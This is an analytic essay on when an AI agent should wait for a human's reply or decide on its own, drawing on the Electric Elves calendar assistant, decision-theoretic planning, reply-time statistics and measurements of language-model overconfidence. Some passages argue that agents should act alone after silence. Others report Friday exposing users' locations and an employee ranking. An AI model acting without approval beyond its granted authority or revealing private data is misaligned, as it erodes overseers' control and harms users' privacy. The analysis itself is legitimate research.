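Friday's MDP has about 2,800 states for each meeting. A state includes the user's location, the time relative to the meeting, the status of the meeting and any response from the user. It also includes the original meeting time, because the penalty for moving a meeting depends on how far it has moved from the time people first expected. Scerri and colleagues attribute the large number of states to the fine division of time.

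The MDP calculates the quality of Friday's decisions from what might happen after each announcement, so nobody has to supply it as a number. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes, for instance, its user might arrive at the new time, which is the best outcome, or arrive at the original time and find nobody there. The program weights each outcome by its probability given the user's location, which it uses as a proxy for her intentions. If she is still away from the department shortly before the meeting, she probably won't be on time.

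The rewards have four parts. A meeting has some value if it takes place, and more if the user attends. The reward falls if she is late, because the other attendees lose time. Each delay carries the penalty described earlier, which limits Friday to three delays. Contacting the user also lowers the reward, and a message to a phone lowers it more than a dialogue box on a workstation.

In one policy for a class of meetings, Friday asks the user and then waits. If she hasn't answered when the world reaches a certain later state, Friday delays the meeting by 15 minutes without consulting her. This strategy is written HD. If the user moves to a different place, Friday may do something else under the same policy, with no new planning.

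The MDP treats a user's reply as always correct. If she asks for a 15-minute delay, the program plans as if she will arrive at the new time. People who are often late may miss the new time too, so the MDP overestimates the value of asking.

### Rules that users can impose

The quality of the policy depends on how accurate the designer's probabilities and rewards are, and a user may have better information. A user who always answers promptly in her office could tell Friday so, but she is unlikely to express it as a transition probability. Friday could learn this from experience, but that might take many interactions. Scerri and colleagues instead let users set constraints that forbid or require particular actions or states.

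Some users forbade their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others specified that in certain situations, such as when the user was in the office at the time of a meeting, the assistant could take no action except asking. The agent must have no chance of reaching a forbidden state and must be certain to reach a required state eventually.

A constraint can affect decisions made long before the situation it describes. If every action in a state is forbidden, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead there. Suppose a user in the running example forbids the agent from leaving the decision unmade at ten minutes. On the five-minute grid, the agent can't wait at minute five, because the human might stay silent until ten. It has to take over then, which lowers its utility from 7.07 to 5.90.

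Scerri and colleagues extend value iteration to plan under constraints. Standard value iteration stores only the expected utility of each state. Their version also records whether the agent risks violating a prohibition and which requirements it is certain to satisfy. When comparing two actions, the algorithm chooses the one that does not risk violating any prohibition. It breaks ties first by the number of requirements satisfied, then by expected utility. They prove that the agent will obey every constraint whenever the algorithm reports that it can. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of constraints.

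Because constraints always outrank utility, they can lower it substantially. With a 30-minute deadline, a user who forbids the agent from ever deciding alone leaves it with H, which has a utility of 2.17, compared with 7.10 for taking over at 13.5 minutes. The algorithm does not weigh the constraint against this loss. The user may still want the constraint if she distrusts the designer's estimate of the agent's quality, but she should know how much utility she is giving up.

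The ordering is also inadequate when no plan is guaranteed to satisfy every requirement. If the user forbids the agent both from deciding alone and from leaving the decision unmade at ten minutes, the agent can't guarantee compliance, because the human might not answer in time. The algorithm detects this and can notify the user. But it records only that a violation is possible, so it ranks a plan with a 1% chance of a violation no higher than one that is certain to violate a requirement. It also can't choose between two actions when each satisfies a requirement that the other doesn't.

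To measure the effect on planning, Scerri and colleagues pooled the ten distinct constraints of all the Electric Elves users. They added these one at a time, in five different orders, to a version of the meeting MDP with 2,760 states. All ten constraints eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly the square root of the original number. Planning took 28% less time, and 53% less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states.

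No single user was able or willing to provide ten constraints, so one person's constraints would save less time than all ten. Even with all ten, very many strategies remained, and Friday still needed the MDP to choose among them.

### Planning in continuous time

The enlarged versions of the meeting MDP had more states because they let Friday make decisions more often. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) present a planner for teams of agents that work with a human in emergencies, where a few seconds can matter. The planner doesn't divide time into steps, because with long steps it might miss the right moment to act, and very short ones would produce too many states to plan for in time.

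Their method uses a time-dependent Markov decision process. Each state has a curve that gives its value at every moment before the deadline, instead of a separate entry for each time step. Each action has a probability distribution for how long it will take. The planner compares the curves for different actions and switches actions where the curves cross. The takeover condition in the running example is one such crossing, between the value of waiting and the constant value of deciding.

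A deadline in this model is the time by which the team must carry out the decision to get any reward. A coarse time grid is much riskier here than in the running example, where a takeover that comes 90 seconds late loses only 0.03.

Schurr and colleagues also drop the assumption that the first decision is final. In their model, either the agent or the human has control, and whoever has it can make a decision or transfer control to the other. The agent may expect the human's decision to be bad for the team, or the human may disagree with the agent's decision. In either case, the team can carry out the decision anyway or first try to resolve the disagreement. All the agents share one plan, so they don't start competing attempts to resolve the same problem.

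In a simple test, the reward was the number of buildings saved from fire, out of ten. An agent's decision saved six buildings if the human agreed with it and five if not. The human needed three seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of one second. Resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. The agent's actions took half a second on average. In the resulting plan, an agent with control hands it to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain. A human with control should try to decide if more than 3.6 seconds remain, and otherwise hand the decision to the agent.

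If the human disagrees with the agent's decision, the team should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. Carrying out the decision immediately saves five buildings, while resolving the disagreement first saves six if there is time and none if there isn't, so trying to resolve it is better only if the chance of finishing in time is more than five in six. Given the mean and standard deviation of the resolution time, this takes about 13.8 seconds, and the team then needs a little longer to carry out the decision.

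The paper's two rewards for human decisions look swapped. It gives 6 for a decision that the agents accept and 7.5 for one that they object to. With these values, resolving an objection would reduce the reward, but the results show an increase.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the planner in DEFACTO, a disaster simulation in which six fire-engine agents worked with a simulated human commander. The human had made a decision that the agents objected to, and the objection was useful half the time. The fires would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds. Across 50 runs per setting, the planner saved more buildings than either always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. Its advantage shrank as the disagreement took longer to resolve. The advantage was smallest, but still statistically significant (p = 0.016), when resolution took an average of 12 seconds with a standard deviation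 of two.

The result for the slowest setting is puzzling, because a resolution at that setting would finish within 8.7 seconds only about one time in twenty, so it should have been almost useless to the planner. The simulated human also followed the same kind of distribution that was built into the planner, so the experiment can't show how well the method works with people who behave differently.

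This version of the planner chooses when to start an action, but none of its four actions interrupts one that has already begun. This is a more basic limitation for an agent waiting for a reply. Once the human starts deciding, the agent can't follow H(T)A, which requires it to take control back after a certain time. Continuous time removes the grid error, but the planner would also need an interrupt action to reproduce the running example's best strategy.

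### When the user's state is hidden

Friday could often see where its user was, but not whether she was paying attention. When part of the state is hidden, the agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it as evidence comes in. This kind of decision problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its policy assigns an action to each belief, because the agent can't know which state it is in.

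The user who may leave her workstation after five minutes illustrates the difference. Suppose Friday no longer sees her leave but checks her keyboard once at that moment. If she is still there, it detects activity 80% of the time, and if she has left, it never does. Activity means that she is certainly at her desk, so Friday should wait until 17.0 minutes. With no activity, the chance that she is still there is

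0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

Friday should then take over at 8.3 minutes, if it also accounts for what her continued silence suggests. This plan is worth 8.07, compared with 7.93 for the best fixed time and 8.16 if Friday could see her leave. One unreliable check of the keyboard therefore provides about 60% of the benefit of knowing where she is.

Planning is difficult because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two hidden states, and each additional hidden state adds another dimension. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) addressed this problem for personal assistants that reschedule meetings and allocate tasks. They used the way such tasks progress to limit which beliefs the agent has to plan for. Adding their techniques to two of the fastest exact algorithms of the time made planning about ten times faster or more.

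In more recent work, the agent often learns a policy from experience instead of calculating it from known probabilities. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a remote operator supervises a robot as it explores and can guide it by setting waypoints. At each step the robot can carry on alone or request help, but it can't observe the operator's expertise or whether help would improve its progress. It learns the value of each action from the rewards over the next several steps plus its current estimate of the rewards after that. The designer doesn't have to specify a response rate or a wait cost, but the robot needs practice before it times its requests well. Scerri and colleagues had the same concern about learning from users, who would have to put up with the agent's mistakes while it learned.

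An agent can't always observe a delay. Friday can't tell whether its user has read an email, and a program that controls a machine over a network may be unable to detect which of its commands are still on their way. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) therefore treats the network problem as a POMDP. Its program sends packets containing several actions, so the machine still has something to do if the next packet is late. Friday could similarly tell colleagues in advance what to do if they hear nothing more, such as starting the meeting without its user at ten past.

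The wording of an agent's message can also affect the delay. *Timing the Message* (2025) trains an assistant to notify people during time-critical tasks, using a simulated human who needs time to understand a message and more time to react. A short warning such as "Slow down!" works quickly but doesn't tell the person for how long, while a longer instruction gets a more precise response later. Scerri and colleagues take the reply-time density as given. If a shorter question gets a faster but less careful answer, the agent must choose the wording and the takeover time together, because the wording changes both the response rate and the quality gap.

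## What if the agent's estimates are wrong or missing?

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its own decision quality, the human's decision quality, the response rate and how fast the wait cost grows. A deployed agent has to estimate all four. We can measure the harm from a bad estimate by calculating the takeover time from the wrong value, then calculating what taking over at that time is worth under the true values.

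| What the agent believes in the running example | Takeover time (minutes) | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 13.5 | 7.10 |
| Its own quality is 0, not 4 | 16.1 | 7.00 |
| Its own quality is 8, not 4 | 8.0 | 6.62 |
| Its own quality is 9.6 or more | never asks | 3.80 |
| Replies take 5 minutes on average, not 10 | 17.0 | 6.91 |
| Replies take 20 minutes on average, not 10 | 10.1 | 6.91 |
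| Costs grow at a rate ω of 0.4, not 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.33 |
| Costs grow at a rate ω of 0.1, not 0.2 | 40.9 | −13.9 |

The response rate and the quality gap affect the takeover time only through their product, so doubling one by mistake has the same effect as doubling the other. In the running example, misestimating either by a factor of r lowers utility by 1.55 × (√r + 1/√r − 2). An estimate that is twice or half the true value lowers utility by only 0.19, so rough estimates are good enough here.

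Errors in ω, the growth rate of costs, do much more harm. An agent that estimates ω at 0.1 waits almost 41 minutes. Only one request in 60 stays unanswered that long, but by then the wait cost is 720. A designer who is unsure how fast costs grow should therefore guess high.

The agent also loses more by overrating itself than by underrating itself. A rating four points too high loses it 0.48, and one four points too low loses it 0.10. If it rates itself above 9.6, the estimated gap is too small to justify even a moment's wait, so it never asks. A right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, so an agent that is right 70% of the time would have to believe it is right 98% of the time to rate itself 9.6.

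### How well do language models judge themselves?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues measured this kind of error on 100 programming tasks. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt each task, then showed each proposed solution to a second copy of the same model and asked how likely the solution was to be correct. All three models predicted far more success than they achieved.

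The table applies their averages to the human and costs from the running example, with 10 for a task done right and −10 for one done wrong.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Takeover time from the prediction | Best takeover time | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 13.0 | 17.4 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 12.2 | 18.3 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 14.9 | 18.0 | 0.24 |

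The losses are small for such large errors because none of the three averages is close to 98%. But an agent deciding whether to ask needs an estimate before it has a solution to review. Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini for an estimate at that stage, letting it read the code but not run or change it, and its predictions averaged 99%. With that estimate, the agent would never ask, and its expected utility would be −5.8, compared with 5.2 at the best takeover time.

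Newer models have replaced these three, but the same bias has appeared elsewhere. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone, and every model was overconfident. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell. In the running example, an agent that overrates its 70% accuracy by 13 points loses only 0.13. An agent that overrates it by 28 points or more never asks and loses 3.30.

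If the error is roughly constant, a designer can subtract it. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction reduced GPT's average calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and success rate) to about one percentage point. An agent with this correction would get its average takeover time about right. Its estimates still might not identify which decisions it is likely to get wrong, information that would also be useful.

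Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on half its decisions and 45% of the time on the other half, for the same average of 70%. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it waits up to 13.5 minutes for a human before every decision, and its average utility is 7.10. Telling them apart raises the average to 7.47, because the agent can then wait up to 4.6 minutes on the easy decisions and 16.6 on the hard ones.

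In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, models rated their confidence after attempting a task. A randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, compared with 50% expected by chance. Predictions made before the attempt did slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, although the models had less information. This may be because a finished solution looks convincing even when it is wrong. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the two methods are not statistically significant.

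*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, but still considers it useful for ranking decisions by reliability. It recommends recalibrating the numbers before treating them as probabilities, as the takeover condition does.

An agent might also revise its estimate while it works. Kaddour and colleagues asked for predictions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a task. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of cases and GPT's in 71%, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that used these revisions in the takeover condition would therefore change its waiting time based on information that barely distinguishes success from failure. Asking another model doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on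 whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Some evidence supports two remedies. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, at about twice the price per task. For GPT, this only lowered every estimate by a similar amount, and the statistical correction does that better. For Claude and Gemini, it also seemed to help identify failures, though this effect was again not statistically significant.

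The other remedy is to train the agent to estimate its chances of success more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent according to how well its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognise early on which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks themselves. It did not clearly learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail, but that matters less for deciding whether to ask a human. The positive results come mainly from a fairly small model in two text-based environments, and a test on simulated online shopping was inconclusive.

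The agent can also misjudge how often the human is right. If the human in the running example is right 80% of the time instead of always, the gap is 2 and the best takeover time is 8.0 minutes. An agent that still waits 13.5 minutes gets 4.13 instead of 4.41. If the human is right less than about 78% of the time, an agent that waits 13.5 minutes would do better not to ask at all.

The agent's estimate of the human's quality may be wrong when the human's job is to click "approve". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, notes that people often pay little attention to permission prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing reviewers directly by inserting harmless proposals that contain a material error, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The agent could then use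 a measured value for the human's quality instead of an assumed one.

### Estimating reply times when some people never answer

An agent can estimate the response rate from a record of its requests, but it will overestimate the rate if it averages only the reply times it observed. Suppose that in the running example it asked 100 questions and took over whenever ten minutes passed without an answer. It would receive about 63 replies, which would take 4.2 minutes on average. The true average is ten minutes, but the slow replies are missing from the record because the agent stopped waiting for them.

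Statisticians call the other 37 waits censored. The agent knows that each reply would have taken more than ten minutes, but not how much more. If the response rate is a constant ρ, a reply after t minutes has density ρ·exp(−ρt), and a wait abandoned after t minutes has probability exp(−ρt). Multiplying these together for n replies and a total waiting time S gives ρⁿ·exp(−ρS), which is largest when

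ρ = n / S.

The total S includes the abandoned waits, so here it is 63 × 4.2 + 37 × 10 = 635 minutes. This gives ρ = 63/635, or 0.1 per minute, which is correct. An agent that counted only the answered requests would estimate ρ as 0.24 per minute, wait until 17.9 minutes and get 6.80.

If the rate may change over time, the agent can estimate it minute by minute, as in the example of the hundred text messages. But these estimates don't cover the time after the agent's longest wait. An agent that always takes over at ten minutes should therefore log answers that arrive later, even though they no longer affect the decision.

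Measured reply times suggest that the response rate does change. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied replies among two million Yahoo Mail users. The most common reply time was two minutes, half the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90% came within a day. But the average was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. With a constant response rate and the same median, the average would have been 68 minutes.

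The response rate for these emails is about 0.015 per minute over the first 47 minutes and about 0.0012 over the rest of the first day. Both rates are too optimistic for an agent because they come only from messages that received a reply, between pairs of people who had each replied to the other at least five times. Kooti and colleagues also found that people who received more email answered a smaller fraction of it, but no more slowly. For a busy user, an agent should probably raise its estimate of the chance of no answer but leave its estimate of the average reply time unchanged.

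Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the curve. An earlier analysis described email waiting times with a power law, and *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* tests the power law against a log-normal distribution. Under either distribution, the response rate eventually falls as the wait goes on. The paper also notes that the earlier data didn't show which emails were replies. If someone received an email and wrote back about something unrelated three days later, the earlier analysis counted that as a three-day reply. An agent that tracks its own requests should number them so that it can match each reply to its request.

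Other media are faster. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's customer-service chats, customers spent an average total of 261 seconds responding over a whole conversation, and staff spent 171. But the people in those chats had already started talking, so the figures are little help in estimating how long someone will take to answer a question they haven't noticed.

For AI agents, the best published figures concern pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can merge or reject. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that performance fixes submitted by coding agents took a median of 1.2 hours to be merged and 24.3 hours to be rejected, with 26% of rejections taking more than a week. After a day, about half of the fixes that will be rejected are still open, compared with fewer than a quarter of those that will be merged. An agent that takes over after a long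 silence should therefore be less confident that the human would have agreed with it.

Some of those rejections weren't human decisions. The coding agent Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests with a standard message about inactivity, usually after almost nine days, and 26 of them contained no text from a human. Anyone who counts these closures as human replies is measuring Devin's timeout. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that connects a language model to its tools and its user, describes a similar confusion. If the software restarts while a request for approval is open, the closing process returns "cancel", which the system treats as a refusal.

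It is harder to find out how quickly people approve an agent's individual actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists approval latency among the evidence that firms ought to collect, but it doesn't give a distribution of approval times. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released timestamped records in *TraceLab* of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with Claude Code and Codex. The pause between an agent's final answer and the user's next message is often longer than the provider keeps the conversation in its fast memory. That pause includes reading, thinking and typing a new request, so it isn't an approval time. For Claude Code, the records give the time from each tool call's request to its result, which presumably includes any wait for approval as well as the time the tool took to run.

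### What silence says about whether anyone is there

The response rate can fall even if no user becomes slower. Suppose half of an agent's users answer in five minutes on average and the other half in an hour, each at a constant rate. At first the response rate is 0.11 per minute. After 20 minutes of silence, the agent is almost certainly waiting for one of the slow users, so the rate has fallen to 0.02 per minute.

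In the extreme case, the slow users never answer. Let the human be present with probability 0.8, in which case they reply at a constant rate of 0.2 per minute, and otherwise absent for good. An absent human is always silent, and a present one is still silent after t minutes with probability exp(−0.2t). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent human is present is

P(t) = 0.8·exp(−0.2t) / (0.8·exp(−0.2t) + 0.2).

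Only a present human can answer, so the response rate is h(t) = 0.2·P(t). Let the wait cost rise from zero by 0.3 a minute, and keep the gap of 6. The takeover condition is then

0.2 × P(T) × 6 = 0.3,

which gives P(T) = 0.25. The agent should stop waiting when the chance that anyone is there has fallen to one in four. At that point the odds of presence are 1 to 3. They began at 4 to 1 and shrink by a factor of exp(−0.2t), so 4·exp(−0.2T) = 1/3 and T = 5 × ln 12 = 12.4 minutes.

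| Minutes of silence | Chance the human is present | Gain from waiting, per minute | Cost of waiting, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 12.4 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The gain falls steadily while the cost stays level, so the value peaks at 12.4 minutes. Taking over then is worth 6.55, compared with 4 for deciding at once.

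Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should wait indefinitely if the penalty for waiting rises steadily and the human is certain to be present. That advice fails if there is a one-in-five chance that the human is absent, because an agent that never takes over will then sometimes wait forever, making its expected utility minus infinity.

Many current agents use strategy H and wait forever. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tested five agent systems, and four of them leave a request for approval open with no time limit. The paper describes two alternatives, refusing the action after a timeout or sending one reminder and continuing to wait. It favours a rule that running software must never answer for the person. This protects the user from actions nobody approved, and the paper accepts that the agent may stall as a result. But a timeout that refuses the action is also a form of H(T)A,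 in which the agent's own decision is always "no". If refusing is safe and delay is harmful, there seems to be little reason for the agent to stall, provided it records the refusal as its own decision.

The takeover time depends, though not very sharply, on the agent's initial estimate of the chance that the human is present. An agent that starts from 0.95 waits 20.2 minutes, and one that starts from 0.5 waits 5.5 minutes. If the true chance is 0.8, the first agent loses 0.23 through its mistake and the second loses 0.48. An agent that starts from 0.25 or below shouldn't ask the human at all.

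A signal that the human is present is worth much more than a better guess. If the agent could find out at the start, it would wait as long as necessary for a present human, who is worth 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, and decide at once if there were none. The average is 7.60, an improvement of 1.05. An acknowledgement such as "I'm looking at it" therefore has value even though it doesn't contain the answer. (The hidden-state planners described earlier use the same kind of updating, with more states and more kinds of evidence.)

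Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning for an agent that searches old records before troubling a human. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and each search finds an answer that is there with probability α, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = p·α·(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p·(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.18, this is the present-or-absent model in one-minute steps. Repeated failures suggest there is nothing to find, so the agent should eventually stop searching. In their model, however, the human is equally likely to be available in every period, regardless of the past, so the agent learns nothing from an hour of silence. They also assume the agent knows p and α, and leave the case where it doesn't to future research.

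### With no distribution at all

A new agent with no records and no sensible guess about reply times can still limit its losses with a rule from the ski-rental problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) describes a skier who doesn't know how many days the trip will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs B. A skier who knew the trip's length would rent throughout if it was shorter than B days, and otherwise buy on the first morning.

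Waiting for the human is like renting, because the loss grows each minute, and taking over is like buying, because the agent gives up the quality gap once. Losses here are relative to an instant answer from the human, which would be worth 10. If the reply would come after R minutes, waiting for it loses 0.3R and deciding at once loses 6. An agent that knew R in advance would choose the smaller loss.

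The rule is to wait until the accumulated wait cost equals the gap, which here takes 6/0.3 = 20 minutes, and then take over. If the reply comes sooner, after R minutes, the agent loses 0.3R, as it would have with hindsight. Otherwise it loses 6 by waiting and another 6 by taking over, whereas with hindsight it would have decided at once and lost only 6. Its loss is therefore at most twice the hindsight loss, whatever the human does.

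No other fixed takeover time gives as good a guarantee. An agent that takes over at ten minutes loses 3 + 6 = 9, but if the answer was about to arrive, waiting a moment longer would have kept the loss to 3. An agent that takes over at 40 minutes loses 12 + 6 = 18, three times the 6 it would have lost by deciding at once.

The agent can improve the guarantee by choosing its takeover time at random, so that no reply time is bad for every choice. Let y be the wait cost at which the reply would arrive and g the gap. The agent draws the wait cost z at which it will take over from the density

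p(z) = exp(z/g) / (g·(e − 1)), for z between 0 and g.

If the reply would come at a wait cost of y, with y no larger than g, the agent loses z + g when z is below y, and loses y otherwise. The expected loss is

∫₀ʸ (z + g)·p(z) dz + y·∫ᵧᵍ p(z) dz.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to y is g·p(y) plus the probability that z is larger than y. For y up to g, the first term is exp(y/g)/(e − 1) and the second is (e − exp(y/g))/(e − 1), so they add up to e/(e − 1). Neither loss changes after y reaches g, so the expected loss is always e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the hindsight loss. In the example, the agent takes over after 11.6 minutes on average, and never later than 20.

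This bound holds only on average, as *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) emphasises. About 6% of the time, the randomly drawn takeover time falls within the first two minutes. If the answer would have come at two minutes, the agent then loses at least ten times as much as it needed to. To limit this risk, a designer can cap the probability that the ratio of actual to minimum loss exceeds a chosen level, and accept a slightly worse average.

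The table shows how much an agent loses by ignoring the reply distribution. It compares both rules with the best plan for an agent that knows the distribution, using the linear wait cost of 0.3 a minute.

| How the human really replies | Best plan | Best utility | Take over at 20 minutes | Random takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, average 10 minutes | Wait indefinitely | 7.00 | 6.59 | 5.90 |
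| Present with probability 0.8, as above | Take over at 12.4 minutes | 6.55 | 6.33 | 6.24 |
| Constant rate, average 60 minutes | Decide at once | 4.00 | 0.60 | 1.93 |
| Never | Decide at once | 4.00 | −2.00 | 0.51 |

The 20-minute rule is nearly as good as knowing the distribution when the human usually answers. It also works when costs accelerate. In the original running example, the wait cost has risen by 6 after 17.2 minutes, and taking over then is worth 6.90, only 0.21 less than the optimum. The rule does poorly with a human who seldom answers, because it makes the agent wait for someone it should never have asked. The guarantee only ensures that the loss isn't more than double. The random rule does better with the two unresponsive humans and worse with the other two.

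If the agent knows only the average reply time, and that average is short enough, *The Transactional Conflict Problem* gives a random rule with a better bound. Knowing that the average is ten minutes, half the 20-minute limit, lowers the ratio from 1.58 to 1.35.

A signal can help even when the agent doesn't know the average. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) assume that the skier receives one message, equally likely to arrive at any moment of the trip. For the agent, this might be a notice that the human has opened the request. The message has no content, but the agent can use its timing to estimate the length of the whole wait, which lowers the best ratios to about 1.48 for a fixed rule and 1.44 for a random one. Real read receipts probably don't arrive so evenly, since someone who opens a message may well answer it straight away.

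An agent that only partly trusts its predicted distribution can combine the two approaches. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) studies rules that follow a predicted distribution but limit the damage if it is wrong. In a simple version, the agent calculates the takeover time from the prediction but keeps it between ten and 40 minutes. The loss is then at most three times the hindsight loss. If the agent correctly predicts that replies take an hour on average, it takes over at ten minutes and gets 2.16, compared with 0.60 if it ignores the prediction. If it correctly predicts an average of ten minutes, it gets 6.95, almost the full 7.00.

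These guarantees depend on the agent knowing the wait cost and the quality gap. If it rates its own quality at 8 instead of 4, it believes the gap is 2 and takes over after 6.7 minutes instead of 20. It could then lose 8 when the best choice in hindsight would have lost 2, so the bound on its loss rises from two to four times the hindsight loss.

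## How well did the model work in practice?

The Electric Elves used the model to manage real calendars. According to Scerri and colleagues, ten people in one research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000, usually with five to ten Friday assistants running around the clock. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings that someone cancelled because of travel, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. If these proportions held for the whole group, Friday delayed about 175 meetings by itself.

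None of the four early failures happened again after the planning method replaced the decision trees. Scerri and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of success. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members sent each other very few emails about late meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that a local Subway owner suggested marketing to computers.

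This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. We don't know how many decisions the trees made before they produced four bad failures, or how many of the 700 meetings came after the switch. Even if the planner handled all of them, no disasters in 700 meetings is compatible with a true disaster rate of up to about one in 230. One of the four failures, a run of almost 50 delays, could also have been prevented more simply. Friday's designers gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, and the same cap would have stopped that run under the old trees.

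The number of delays shows that Friday was active, but not that its decisions were right, since an agent that postponed meetings needlessly would also have produced many delays. Half of all meetings is a lot to delay, and there is no figure for how many the group delayed before it had assistants.

The users belonged to the research group that developed Friday, and several wrote the papers. They knew how Friday worked and had good reasons to put up with it. They also judged whether its decisions were reasonable, but Scerri and colleagues concede that this feedback is too subjective to show whether a decision was optimal.

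A randomised trial would have been better evidence, but it would have needed more meetings than the group had. In the running example, taking over at 13.5 minutes is worth 1.20 more than taking over at five. That is a large gain, but a single decision is worth about 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, so the results vary widely between meetings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would have needed about 520 decisions for each takeover time. They could hardly have distinguished good timing from mediocre timing by casual observation over seven months.

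Checking the model's inputs would have been much easier. The paper gives average reply times of five minutes, an hour and two days as round figures, without supporting data. A hundred timed replies from users at their workstations would have been enough to estimate their average reply time to within about 10%, if the response rate is constant, and to show whether the rate is constant.

### What the reward function left out

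Tambe, Bowring and colleagues looked back on the project in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008). They had set out to study how software agents coordinate as a team, and hadn't anticipated that adjustable autonomy, privacy and the social norms of an office would become research problems too.

Friday posted its user's location on a web page, which helped colleagues find people. But users felt they had less privacy, and some worried about the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch. Some also began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 44* lists the published locations as a violation of privacy. Another problem it lists is that the agents revealed a ranking of employees by value, which they used to settle conflicts between meetings.

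The ranking is especially awkward for this kind of model because Friday needs a number for how much a person's attendance is worth to decide whether a meeting should wait for them. Colleagues usually keep such judgements to themselves. The reward function included the time that people lost in the meeting room, but not the harm done when an assistant publishes its user's whereabouts or reveals who matters less, so the best strategy under that function can still cause offence.

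### Comparing the model with the planner

Scerri and colleagues also checked whether Friday's planner, the Markov decision process (MDP), behaved as the simpler mathematical model predicted. They used the model to calculate the expected utility of four strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations, then looked at which strategy the MDP followed. They compared only cases in which the user didn't move, because the model assumes users stay where they are.

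| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Followed by the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
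| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The user is an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. Scerri and colleagues report an exact match, except for a slight discrepancy in the first row, if you ignore postponements (D) before the user is asked. But the first row seems to match too, because DDHDA without its two opening postponements is HDA, which has the highest utility in that row. The only doubtful case is the large meeting with the user away, where A and HA tie at 14.6. The tie makes sense because, as in the running example, a user who takes an hour to reply is hardly worth asking.

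The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the MDP follows HA in five of the six cases once the opening postponements are removed. Always guessing HA would have done nearly as well as the model. The exception is the first row, where the model puts HDA ahead by only 0.15, a difference too small to be reliable given how rough the inputs were.

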